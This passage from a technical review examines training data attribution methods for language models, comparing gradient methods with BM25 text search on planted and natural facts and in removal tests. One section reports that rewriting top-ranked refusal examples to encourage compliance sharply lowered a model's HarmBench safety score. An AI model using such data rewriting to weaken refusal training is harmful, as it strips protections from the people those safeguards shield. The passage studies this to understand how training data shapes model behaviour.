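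Chang and colleagues also have evidence that cross-entropy is sometimes the better choice. Of the functions they tried for computing gradients, including the log-odds, cross-entropy worked best. They also raised TRAK's MRR on T-REx by applying the factor $1-p$ word by word, whereas Yu and colleagues improved most methods by removing the factor.

The difference may come from which tokens the models predict confidently. The CATT models memorised their supporting documents, so the words that identify a fact are among the tokens whose gradients cross-entropy suppresses. A model trained on two passes through C4 has memorised few of its passages. Its most confident predictions are probably word endings and stock phrases, and suppressing those removes noise. If so, CATT overstates how much saturation hurts attribution for facts learned in pretraining, except perhaps for very common facts.

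### Look-alike documents

In a second version of the function task, Yu and colleagues added one distractor for every supporting document. Each distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g2(41) is v2", that copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer but is about a different function.

Averaged over the five values of N, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06 and TRAK's from 0.36 to 0.00. No gradient method averaged more than 0.15. BM25's recall stayed almost the same, at 0.96, because the query's function symbol doesn't appear in any distractor.

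Resemblance to the query is only part of the reason. The distractors were also much shorter than the supporting documents and the models had learned them less well, and both differences raised their scores:

- TRAK's weight for a whole document, 1 minus the average probability of its tokens, was 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors and 0.007 to 0.009 for the supporting documents, which the models had memorised. The distractors therefore had a 20- to 30-fold advantage, enough to put one of them first for every query.
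- The standard document score is an average over tokens. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a supporting document about 240, so each token of the distractor counts about 20 times as much. When Yu and colleagues added up the token scores without dividing by length, EK-FAC's recall rose from 0.06 to 0.44.

Natural corpora contain short fragments, which also ranked high in the Wikipedia deletion experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues. But in T-REx the distractors and the supporting documents are both single sentences, so length should matter much less. CATT has no distractors that match the supporting documents in both length and how well the model learned them, so it can't separate the effect of resemblance from the effects of those two factors.

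Also, ranking a distractor first may not always be a mistake. A distractor trains the model to write v2 after the query's exact wording, so it may well have contributed to the answer, even though it contains nothing about f2.

### Scoring only the most telling tokens

Yu and colleagues looked at how the scores were spread over the words of individual documents. In one document that states the relevant rule, the cross-entropy scores were highest on the names of the items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the scores were highest on the outcome words, Cedar and Birch, and the document ranked 12th.

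On the function task with log-odds, the answer symbol appeared among a document's ten highest-scoring positions 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance. With cross-entropy, it appeared there only 0.2 to 1.3 times as often as expected by chance.

They therefore made two changes. They computed the gradients from the log-odds, and they scored each document by the average of its ten highest token scores, ignoring the rest. The table shows recall before and after, averaged over N. (TRAK and TracIn are versions that work layer by layer, because the standard versions don't give a score for each token.)

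| Method | Functions, before | Functions, after | Functions with distractors, before | Functions with distractors, after | Rules, before | Rules, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| TracIn | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
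| TRAK | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | – | 0.96 | – | 1.00 | – |

Among the six methods that normally use cross-entropy, the gains ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient dot product, averaged over all three settings and all numbers of facts and documents.

The two changes matter to different degrees for different methods. On functions without distractors, switching to log-odds alone raised the dot product from 0.07 to 0.99, while keeping only the top ten cross-entropy scores raised it to just 0.12, so the dot product's problem there was saturation. Token selection alone raised EK-FAC from 0.59 to 0.89, so dilution was a larger part of its problem.

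With distractors, the dot product needed both token selection and log-odds to work well. In one model with fifty documents per function, it scored 0.01 originally, 0.30 with token selection alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone and 1.00 with both.

TrackStar is the exception, since the changes brought it only to 0.13 with distractors. Yu and colleagues suspect that TrackStar's scaling to unit length gives short documents too much weight, though they didn't check this.

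The rules remain difficult for every gradient method. Each function has its own answer, but fifty rules share two answers, so finding the outcome word isn't enough to identify which rule a document states. Natural facts are more like the rules than the functions, because many of them share a popular answer.

Top-token scoring also requires choosing how many tokens to keep. The best number was larger for the rules than for the functions, and a developer working with real data would have no labels for tuning it.

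### Resemblance that predates the learning

CATT's functions are new symbols with random starting values, whereas the model has already encountered real names in earlier training. A query and a document about English football may have similar gradients before fine-tuning because the model already processes them similarly. That similarity isn't evidence that the model learned anything from the document during fine-tuning.

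In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this similarity by subtraction. They replaced an entity in some news summaries with a wrong one, such as England with China, and fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on the summarisation data. When a model made the same substitution in a new summary, they tried to trace the error to the altered examples. Their method subtracts each example's influence score in the original model from its score in the fine-tuned model. It also averages over several checkpoints and compares the model's wrong outputs with correct ones.

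With Llama-2-7B and the England–China substitution, 71% of the method's top 500 examples contained the same substitution, compared with 15.8% without the subtraction. The figure was 50.8% for BM25, 24.2% for TracIn and 20.6% for TRAK. Wu and colleagues call this measure recall, but it is precision, the share of retrieved examples that are correct.

The gradient methods did worse than BM25 on altered facts here, whereas most of them did about as well as BM25 or better on the altered facts that Jiao and colleagues used. The difference may come from the documents, since news articles are long and share a lot of content unrelated to the substitution.

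The subtraction result comes from one model and one substitution, so it is only suggestive. The remedy would also be hard to apply to pretraining, where the only earlier model is an unfinished checkpoint.

### Indirect support

Not all of the top passages TrackStar retrieved from C4 stated the fact. Chang and colleagues found that some of those that didn't strengthened the model's priors about a type of relation, and others made a common entity or a name more likely. A model completing "Carleton College is located in the following country:" could get the answer partly from thousands of passages about other American colleges. A benchmark that only accepts sentences about Carleton College would count all of those passages as errors.

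Invented facts mostly lack indirect support, meaning other facts from which the model could infer them. FTRACE-Synth links entities at random, and in CATT the value of f2 doesn't help predict the value of f3. Tests on invented facts therefore can't measure how much indirect support lowers scores on natural facts.

### How much of the gap does CATT explain?

CATT shows that properties of natural text are enough to produce low scores. Its facts are invented and its labels are complete, yet TRAK and EK-FAC did much worse when the facts had many documents or distractors. Scores on planted facts therefore depend on how researchers plant them, and a benchmark with one short document per fact could make a method look much better than it would be on a real corpus.

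It doesn't follow that redundancy, distractors and dilution cause the whole gap on natural facts, for several reasons:

- Most gradient methods scored badly in CATT even with one document per function and no distractors. Jiao and colleagues, who made only five passes over their data, got an MRR of about 0.77 from the dot product on altered facts in both 1B models. The 200 passes in CATT may have created a degree of saturation that is unusual in practice.
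- Fine-tuning damaged the models. Qwen3.5-4B answered 49.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. After fine-tuning on ten documents per fact, it answered 31.5% correctly for the functions, 19.7% for the functions with distractors and 33.9% for the rules.
- The largest candidate pool in the main experiments had 5,000 documents, compared with 365 million passages in C4, and the number of documents per fact stopped at fifty.

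The strongest evidence that saturation and dilution don't fully explain the gap is that the two corrections work much less well on natural facts. Yu and colleagues also tested the methods on 50 real facts from FTRACE-TREx that mT5-small had learned in fine-tuning, and let each method pick as many examples as there were labelled supporting examples in total. On average, the dot product found 8% of a fact's supporting examples with the standard score and 18% with both corrections, while BM25 found 76%. If saturation and dilution were the main reasons for the gap, the corrected dot product should have come much closer to BM25, as it did on the invented functions.

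## How much of the gap comes from the tests rather than the facts?

Much of the gap may come from the tests, at least for methods that ignore gradient size. In DATE-LM, an altered fact has about six times as many supporting documents as a real one. A rough calculation suggests that this difference alone could produce about three quarters of the MRR gap for gradient cosine, but only about a quarter for gradient dot product. The tests for altered and real facts also differ in wording, labels and the definition of support, so the rest of the gap isn't purely an effect of the facts.

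### How the two halves differ

DATE-LM is the best case to examine, because Jiao and colleagues used the same models, methods and fine-tuning recipe for both halves. Several other things still changed along with the origin of the facts:

| | Altered facts | Real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting examples per query | About 62 | 10 |
| Examples in the pool | 5,473 | 6,708 |
| What counts as support | Probably any example with the same substitution | A sentence labelled as stating the fact |
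| Who made the labels | The researchers, by editing the answers | T-REx's matching software |
| Supporting examples in BM25's top 50 | 28% | 83% |
| Form of an example | A short prompt followed by the answer | An instruction to fill the blank in a Wikipedia sentence |

Pool size hardly differs here, but it matters a great deal in comparisons between papers, as TRAK's collapse on the full set of T-REx sentences showed. In another example, *FASTTRACK* used one fixed pool of 10,000 real examples instead of the few hundred per query in the 2022 benchmark. TracIn's first result was right for 19% of the 100 queries, and 5% of its top ten results were right, compared with 83% and 66% for BM25.

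A larger pool doesn't hurt every method equally. The same study also tested another pool, made up of evidence for claims taken from Wikipedia revisions. When that pool grew from 10,000 items to 100,000, BM25's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell only from 0.55 to 0.53. Most of the added items presumably shared few words with the queries.

### The arithmetic of supporting documents

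Suppose that a method orders the pool at random and that a share $p$ of the documents are supporting. The chance that the first supporting document comes at rank $r$ is about $p(1-p)^{r-1}$, so the expected reciprocal rank is

$$\sum_{r\ge 1} \frac{p(1-p)^{r-1}}{r} = \frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}$$

This gives 0.01 for 10 supporting documents in 6,708 and 0.05 for 62 in 5,473. The 0.04 difference is trivial next to gaps of 0.5 or more.

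The number of supporting documents matters much more for a method that is better than random but far from perfect. If each document independently has a 5% chance of reaching the top ten, the chance that at least one does is 40% with 10 documents and 96% with 62, even though the method is no better at recognising any single document.

Working backward through the formula gives a rough estimate of how much the count contributes. On Pythia-1B, the gradient cosine had an MRR of 0.350 on real facts. The formula gives that score when $p$ is 0.16, as if about one in six documents near the top of the list were supporting. The altered half has 62 supporting documents and 5,411 others, while the real half has 10 and 6,698, so the ratio of supporting documents to others is 7.7 times as high in the altered half. Multiplying the odds by 7.7 raises $p$ to about 0.6, which gives an MRR of 0.76, compared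 with the measured 0.836 on altered facts.

The table repeats this for four methods and averages the results over the three models. It leaves out LESS because its score on the 8B model is doubtful, and EK-FAC and DataInf because they have no scores for that model.

| Method | MRR, real facts | MRR projected for 62 documents | MRR, altered facts | Recall@50, real facts | Recall@50, altered facts |
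|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Representation similarity | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The projection closes 0.40 of the 0.52 gap for gradient cosine and nearly all of the gap for representation similarity. It closes only 0.15 of the 0.57 gap for the dot product, so the number of documents does little to explain why methods sensitive to gradient size fail.

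These projections are probably too high, because they assume that a method does equally well on every query. If it succeeds completely on a third of the queries and fails completely on the rest, extra documents help much less. The figure of 62 is also an estimate. It assumes an even spread over the substitutions and the broad definition of support. The effect would be smaller under a narrower definition.

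Recall@50, the share of supporting documents that a method ranks in its top 50, provides a check because adding supporting documents doesn't raise it. A random ordering would score just under 0.01 in both halves. With 62 supporting documents and only 50 places, recall on altered facts can't exceed 0.81, so having more documents should, if anything, lower it slightly. Yet the gradient cosine's recall was nearly three times as high on altered facts as on real ones, so each supporting document was easier to find.

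The same check shows that BM25's MRR was almost the same in the two halves partly because altered facts had more supporting documents, which made up for BM25's much lower recall on those facts.

The imbalance was smaller in the 2022 benchmark, with about 124 supporting examples per invented fact and an average of 83 per real one. The same projection raises TracIn's score on real facts there only from 0.49 to 0.57, a small part of the 51-point gap. The effect could be larger, since the facts mT5 learned in fine-tuning had fewer supporting examples than those it learned in pretraining.

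### Wording, labels and the definition of support

Rewording the queries can change scores a lot even when the facts stay the same. On the paraphrased queries in *FASTTRACK*, the share of queries for which BM25's first result was right fell from 83% to 62%, and the share of supporting examples in its top ten fell from 36% to 28%. Scores would presumably drop by a similar amount for altered or invented facts.

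Label errors are probably a smaller factor, though no study has measured how much they contribute to the gap. One query in *FASTTRACK* asks where "President of the Executive Yuan" is a legal term, with the answer Taiwan. The sentence T-REx labels as support is about a man who was Governor of Taiwan Province and later Vice President, and it never mentions that office. The researchers call this an apparent labelling error.

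Errors like this lower the score of any method that ranks such sentences correctly. But BM25 reached an MRR of 0.68 to 0.85 on DATE-LM's real facts with the same labels, so the labels don't prevent a high score. The errors could explain a large gap only if most of the sentences the software missed share few words with the query, because a gradient method might find those but BM25 wouldn't.

The definition of support may matter more. In FTRACE, a sentence counts as support no matter which of its names the researchers blanked out. *FASTTRACK* reports that TracIn couldn't find supporting examples when their blank was in a different place from the query's, because the model had to predict a different word. DATE-LM's altered half avoids this problem, because the supporting examples for a query probably all end in the query's answer. It would avoid the problem just as well if the answers were true.

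### Would invented text that reads like ordinary text be a fairer test?

Most planted facts come in short or formulaic documents. Two data sets instead use invented text that looks more like pretraining data. This removes some of the differences between planted and natural facts, but it also weakens the main advantage of planting, which is knowing which documents the model learned each fact from.

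One is FakeWiki, the set of 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles in Li and colleagues' *DataDignity*. Three language models wrote the articles. The researchers then deleted near-duplicates, along with any article whose title a language model judged to be the name of something real. Each article has five short questions and several variants:

- paraphrases, which keep the facts and change the wording
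- camouflaged versions, which hide the five answers in an article about an unrelated subject
- the decoys with missing or changed facts, which the researchers call anti-documents

The models trained on the articles and variants but not on the questions. The table shows how often each method ranked a valid source in its top ten, averaged over nine models. The hybrid combines text search with a score based on the model's activations, and the trained ranker learned from labelled examples. None of the methods uses gradients.

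| Form of the question | Best of eleven text searches | Hybrid | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Many words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Surrounded by filler | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

The best text search scored 44 points lower on indirect questions than on plain ones, and the trained ranker almost 60 points lower, even though the facts, models and documents were the same. Changing only the questions therefore shifted scores about as much as switching from planted to natural facts did in DATE-LM. However, the measures differ, and Li and colleagues designed the indirect questions to be hard.

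Some of FakeWiki's labels are questionable. The instructions for the camouflaged versions call for each answer to appear once, possibly as a synonym or a pun, in an article that doesn't mention the question. A model could hardly learn from such an article which made-up person or place the answer belongs to, yet the benchmark counts it as a correct source. The benchmark also always counts decoys as wrong, even though a decoy that changes a fact is the likely source when the model repeats the changed version.

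Some of the text-search scores are also hard to reconcile. One search uses a small embedding model (SBERT-MiniLM) to compare the question and answer with each article. On plain questions, it succeeded 77% of the time for TinyLlama and 29% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Mistral-7B it scored 40.6%, while the hybrid, which combines this search with an activation score, scored 77.4%. Yet Li and colleagues report that the hybrid gained only 2 points on average over the better of its two parts, and they describe the activation score as weak on its own. The text-search scores for some models may be too low.

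Li and colleagues list other limitations. Their question styles don't cover the ways people really phrase things, the labels apply to whole documents instead of sentences, and a top-ten score doesn't measure how confident a method should be. They also warn that a high ranking doesn't prove a document caused an answer.

The other data set, *FICTIONALQA*, raises a more basic problem. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write 15 documents about each, in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. They told it to avoid science fiction so that the events would be plausible. They removed duplicate questions and any that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the documents, which left 3,036 of the original 7,500 questions.

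They then trained models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. In one experiment the documents about two thirds of the events went into training and the rest stayed out. Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice questions with four options about both groups:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
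| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about. Training on web text alone produced no such improvement, so the gain came from the fiction. But hardly any of it came from the documents that state each answer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models were "primarily learning distributionally, not atomically", meaning they picked up general patterns in the fiction more than individual facts.

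Part of this comes from flaws in the questions. The software that picked the wrong options included "Western and Eastern" in about a third of the questions, and the model often chose it before training. Learning to reject it accounts for 26% of the newly correct answers on trained events and 30% on the others. Some wrong options were also nearly the same as the right one, such as "shared suffering and humanity" beside "shared suffering". Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect the events overlap more than they intended, but comparing names and words in the documents didn't explain which questions improved. They later generated a second set of options to avoid these flaws, but the results here use the original set.

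An attribution benchmark built on these questions would label the 15 documents about an event as the source of the model's answers, which would be wrong for many questions. A method that correctly pointed to documents about other events could score zero. The problem might be smaller if the model had to write the answer itself, because general patterns help much more with choosing between options than with recalling an invented name.

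The experiments also suggest that bare statements of facts are a poor substitute for ordinary text. GPT-4o wrote the documents from structured fact sheets, and training on the sheets themselves improved the models' answers least, although the models had nearly memorised the sheets. But there were only 100 sheets, so the models saw each one far more often than each document, and the experiments can't separate the effect of style from the effect of repetition.

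Neither data set shows whether realistic text narrows the accuracy gap between planted and natural facts. FakeWiki has no natural facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not test any attribution method, and they used real trivia questions only to check whether training on fiction had damaged the models' existing knowledge.

### A design that varies only the origin

To isolate the effect of origin, an experiment would need the same model, pool, number of documents and wording for every kind of fact. One way to do this is to start from real facts that became true after the model's pretraining data ends, so that no earlier text could have taught them. Researchers would collect ten ordinary documents for each fact and check by hand that they state it. They would then assign each fact at random to one of three groups:

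- real facts, with the documents left as they are
- altered facts, with a similar but wrong answer substituted in every document
- invented facts, with made-up names of about the same length substituted for the real ones

One model would train on all the documents, and every method would rank the same pool using the same query templates. Random assignment would spread differences in length, wording and label quality evenly across the groups, and a random ranking would score the same on each group. Made-up names would still be less familiar to the model than real ones, but that is part of the difference between invented and real facts.

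A fourth group could contain facts the model already knew from pretraining, with ten documents per fact. The pretraining sources would be outside the pool, so the labels would be incomplete and the score would mix the effects of prior knowledge and missing labels. Comparing the real and invented groups first would at least show whether truth and familiar names matter when the model has learned both kinds of fact from the same number of documents.

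Researchers usually keep only the facts that the model learned, which could undo the matching between the groups. If invented facts are harder to learn, the ones that remain will be the easiest of their group. Researchers would need to report how many facts each group lost and give the scores with and without this filter.

The experiment wouldn't need to be large. The standard deviation of a reciprocal rank is at most 0.5, so with 200 independent queries per group, a difference of 0.1 in MRR would be at least two standard errors.

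## Do removal and retraining tests show the same gap?

The reversal in ranking scores doesn't appear in removal tests. In DATE-LM, BM25 had a far higher MRR than LESS on real facts. But when Jiao and colleagues deleted each method's top examples and retrained, the models lost more correct answers without LESS's examples than without BM25's. LESS also beat BM25 in this test on altered facts, by a similar margin. The differences are small, though, and the tests lack important controls.

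### Stating a fact and teaching it

A document supports a fact if it states that fact, which anyone can check by reading it. A document influences a model's answer if the model would have answered differently, or less confidently, had it been trained without the document. Support is therefore the same for every model, while influence depends on the model and the rest of its training data.

A passage can state a fact that the model would have learned from other passages anyway, and a passage that never states an answer can still influence it. When Chang and colleagues traced the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, TrackStar's first result stated only that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Across all their facts, 62% of TrackStar's top passages from C4 contained at least part of the answer's name, and many of these didn't state the fact.

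Park and colleagues distinguish fact tracing, which looks for training documents that support a fact, from behavior tracing, which looks for documents that influence the model's output. Text search can do fact tracing without access to the model, but behavior tracing requires a method that uses the model. A gradient method can therefore be good at finding influential documents and still get a poor MRR, which only measures how well it finds supporting ones.

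The most direct measure of influence is a removal test. If $A(S)$ is the accuracy of models trained without the set of documents $S$, the effect of removing $S$ is

$$\text{drop}(S) = A(\varnothing) - A(S)$$

where $A(\varnothing)$ is the accuracy of models retrained on all the data. Retraining is necessary even for $A(\varnothing)$, because a second training run on the same data loses some facts by chance.

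### Removing TRAK's choices

TRAK's MRR on FTRACE-TREx was 0.42, against 0.77 for BM25. To find out why, Park and colleagues chose 50 facts that mT5-small had learned in fine-tuning. They removed three different sets of examples from the 1.56 million in the training data, fine-tuned new models without each set, and averaged the results over eight models.

| Examples removed | Number removed | Drop in accuracy |
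|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All examples labelled as stating the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

The models still answered 88% of the questions correctly after the third set was removed, even though that removal leaves no labelled statement of any of the 50 facts and would be expected to reduce accuracy the most.

Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low MRR is an artifact of the benchmark, not a flaw in TRAK. They suggest three reasons why the labelled examples matter so little:

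- Some labels are wrong, though probably not enough of them to explain such a large difference.
- The model may combine facts. It could learn which country has the largest pyramid from one sentence that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt.
- The model may copy a pattern of wording. A sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean.

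The model may also have partly learned the facts before fine-tuning. Its top-ranked answer was wrong for all 50 at that point, but the correct answer may have ranked second or third. In that case, almost any related example could have moved it to first.

The result is good evidence that the labels are a poor guide to what made these models answer correctly. But BM25 is still better than TRAK at finding text that states a fact.

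The size of the drops is also uncertain, because Park and colleagues assumed that $A(\varnothing)$ was 100%. Yu and colleagues tested this assumption in a similar experiment, and their models retrained with nothing removed got only 86% of the facts right on average. The shortfall in the original experiment was probably no more than about 10 points, since the models trained without BM25's examples still scored 90%. After subtracting 10 points, TRAK's drop would still be at least 24 points, but removing BM25's examples or the labelled ones might have had no effect.

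### A repeat with a control

Yu and colleagues ran an improved removal test on the same data. They also chose 50 facts that mT5-small had learned in fine-tuning, but kept only those it already answered correctly halfway through, to avoid facts it happened to get right at the end. They removed the same number of examples for every method, taking each fact's next-ranked example in turn. They retrained with eight random seeds and compared each model with a control trained on all the data with the same seed. The controls scored between 80% and 92%.

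The table shows results for the largest removal, 11,522 examples, the number labelled as stating any of the 50 facts. "Log-odds" and "top ten" (tokens) mark the two changes that Yu and colleagues also tried on CATT. The last column gives the drop on 5,797 other facts that share a relation, such as "was born in", with one of the 50.

| Method | Drop on the 50 facts, in points | Labelled examples removed | Drop on related facts, in points |
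|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, top ten | 34 | 17% | 11.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 | 27% | 15.3 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Gradient dot product, as published | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Gradient dot product, top ten | 12 | 10% | 5.5 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 22 | 17% | 8.4 |
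| Gradient dot product, log-odds and top ten | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| All labelled examples | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

The standard errors on the 50 facts are 2 to 5 points. Removing every labelled example again had a small effect, though the comparison with the other rows isn't quite fair. The facts average about 230 labelled examples, and the other methods removed roughly that many even for a rare fact, which may have only a few labelled examples. BM25 is the fairer comparison, because it removed as many examples as the gradient methods. It found 76% of the labelled examples, but accuracy fell by only 15 points.

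Switching to log-odds made a large difference to all three gradient methods. The published scores give lower ranks to the examples the model has learned best, which may be the ones that influenced it most.

Scoring only the top ten tokens made little difference. Without log-odds, it added 4 points for EK-FAC and 5 for the dot product, about the size of the errors. With log-odds, it added 2 and 1. It made a much larger difference on the invented functions in CATT, where the documents were over a hundred words long. Most examples in FTRACE-TREx are single sentences, so they contain less irrelevant text to dilute the score.

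### Are the labels irrelevant, then?

The labels are more useful than the 12-point and 9-point drops suggest. Among the ten gradient scores in the table, those that removed more labelled examples also tended to lower accuracy more, with a rank correlation of about 0.93. The pattern mainly fails for BM25 text search, which finds most of the labelled examples but lowers accuracy only a little. A benchmark of supporting documents might therefore be a reasonable way to choose between gradient methods but a poor way to compare them with text search.

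Removing EK-FAC's examples also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relations, by 11 to 15 points. No removal changed accuracy on facts with different relations by more than 4 points. Yu and colleagues explain that some of the top-ranked examples teach the general pattern of answers to a relation. The drop on the chosen facts was about three times as large as the drop on related facts, so most of the effect is still specific to the chosen facts. But a developer who deleted EK-FAC's examples to make a model forget one fact would also make it forget others.

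TRAK's result of 8 points with its published score is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, because it is far below 34 and even below 24. Yu and colleagues removed a third fewer examples, ignored the markers that frame each answer when computing gradients, and computed TRAK scores from one model instead of averaging over ten. The averaging may matter most. In Park and colleagues' tests on a two-class image task, TRAK's predictions correlated with the results of retraining at about 0.5 with a hundred models and 0.096 with one.

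### Altered and real facts in DATE-LM

Jiao and colleagues ran removal tests on both halves of their benchmark. They removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest, for each substitution in the altered half and apparently for each fact in the real half. After retraining, they counted how often the model still gave its original answer, which was the substituted wrong answer for altered facts and the true one for real facts. (The paper's discussion of real facts cites the wrong table, but the captions show which numbers belong to which half.)

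Lower numbers in the table mean the removed examples mattered more. Every model gave these answers in all five attempts before the removal, so each share started at 1.

| Model and kind of fact | BM25 | Representation similarity | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, altered | 0.179 | 0.133 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, altered | 0.222 | 0.283 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, altered | 0.273 | 0.202 | 0.230 |
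| Pythia-1B, real | 0.493 | 0.573 | 0.367 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, real | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, real | 0.393 | 0.400 | 0.293 |

LESS beat BM25 in all six rows, by 0.04 to 0.07 on altered facts and by 0.05 to 0.13 on real ones. By MRR, LESS ranged from level with BM25 to 0.17 ahead on altered facts, but it was 0.41 to 0.84 behind on real ones.

On altered facts, ranking methods by MRR gives roughly the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing the examples they retrieve. The rank correlation is 0.56 on Pythia, 0.76 on Llama-3.2-1B and 0.70 on the 8B model. On real facts, BM25 had the best MRR on all three models, but removing its examples never had the largest effect. This fits the idea that supporting and influential documents are often the same for planted facts and often different for natural ones. Jiao and colleagues present the agreement on altered facts as an advantage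 of using them. It is also a reason to doubt that success on altered facts carries over to real ones, because a method that only finds influential documents would score well on the former and badly on the latter.

These tests are much weaker than the ones on FTRACE-TREx. LESS's lead over BM25 is about three to five questions in every row, and Jiao and colleagues averaged over five sets of answers without reporting repeated retraining. There is also no control with nothing removed. After fine-tuning, Pythia gave the altered answer to only 9% of all the held-back questions, so retraining alone might well change many of these answers, whichever examples were removed.

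LESS beat BM25 on the 8B model's real facts, although LESS's MRR there was only 0.010. It may have found unlabelled examples that mattered more, or the difference of three questions out of 30 may be chance.

Gradient methods also differ more in the effect of removal than in MRR. On the 8B model's altered facts, LESS and the gradient cosine had almost the same MRR, 0.991 and 0.970. But after retraining without the examples each method picked, the model still gave the altered answer 23% of the time for LESS and 1% for the gradient cosine. That difference is about 25 questions, which is too many to explain by chance variation in the answers alone, but one unusual retraining run could have produced it.

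### One extra training step on a pretrained model

All of these tests concern facts learned in fine-tuning, where retraining takes little compute. Nobody can repeat the pretraining of a large model for every set of documents they want to remove, so Chang and colleagues used the tail-patch test. For each of the top ten documents retrieved for a fact, they started from the finished model, took one training step on that document with the pretraining settings, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged the results over all 5,415 facts.

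The table gives the average rise in percentage points for their 8B model.

| Documents from | T-REx sentences | C4 passages |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.90 | 2.11 |
| Labelled supporting sentences | 0.52 | – |
| BM25 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| TRAK | −0.02 | – |

TrackStar's documents had the largest effect in both collections, although BM25 was much better at finding supporting ones.

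However, the tail-patch test takes one training step instead of retraining the model, so it measures what a document would teach the finished model, not what it taught the model during pretraining. If a sentence taught the model a fact early on, another step on it may hardly change the answer because of saturation. This could explain part of the labelled sentences' low score.

The test does not automatically favour gradient methods. The gradient dot product estimates the effect of exactly this kind of step, yet its documents scored only 0.35 on T-REx and 0.04 on C4, both below BM25's.

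It is unclear whether the result holds for other models. When Berdoz and colleagues ran a similar test on a much smaller model, the documents BM25 retrieved had the larger effect. The deletion experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues comes closest to a removal test for pretraining, but they chose the sentences to delete by searching for names, so it doesn't show the effect of deleting text chosen by an attribution method.

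### Do influential examples beat random ones?

A removal test should also compare the examples a method selects with randomly chosen ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, for behaviours instead of facts. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often each declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their influence on this behaviour. Then they deleted the 2.5% of examples at one end of the ranking, or doubled their weight, and retrained from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

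Neither change worked reliably. The effects varied during training, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and were no better than those of changing random examples. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

Deleting the selected examples did little. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers, for instance to say that the question has no reliable answer, had a much stronger effect. Rewriting influential examples changed the behaviour more than rewriting random ones, so the ranking had picked out relevant examples.

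They found the same pattern in one model's refusal of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the model's safety score (higher is safer) was 0.841 after ordinary fine-tuning. Deleting the examples that EK-FAC ranked as most helpful to refusal lowered it to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting those top-ranked examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten the same way.

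These findings are compatible with the removal tests on facts. Thousands of training examples may teach a model when to refuse, and the rest can make up for losing 2.5% of them. A fact usually has far fewer sources, and the drops of 40 points or more on FTRACE-TREx are much larger than any effect of deletion on refusal. But Luo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found little advantage over random selection, and none of the removal tests on facts includes random deletion for comparison.

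The lack of a random-deletion control probably matters little for FTRACE-TREx. Deleting 11,522 random examples would remove only 0.7% of the training data, including about 85 of the labelled examples, so the result should be close to the control with nothing removed. A stricter control would delete random examples that share a relation with the chosen facts, to show how much of the drop comes from losing the general pattern of answers. The omission is more serious in DATE-LM, because its training sets have only a few thousand examples and it has no control of any kind.

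## What does the gap imply for finding hazardous knowledge?

The gap between planted and natural facts matters less to someone who wants one source of a dangerous answer than to someone who wants to delete every source. Developers could use attribution on hazardous knowledge for three purposes, and each needs its own evidence:

- Finding some of the documents behind a dangerous answer. One correct document near the top of the ranking is enough, because a person can read it and check.
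- Removing the ability by deleting the documents that attribution finds. A model retrained without them has to do clearly worse than a control.
- Showing that nothing relevant remains in the training data. The method has to find nearly every relevant document.

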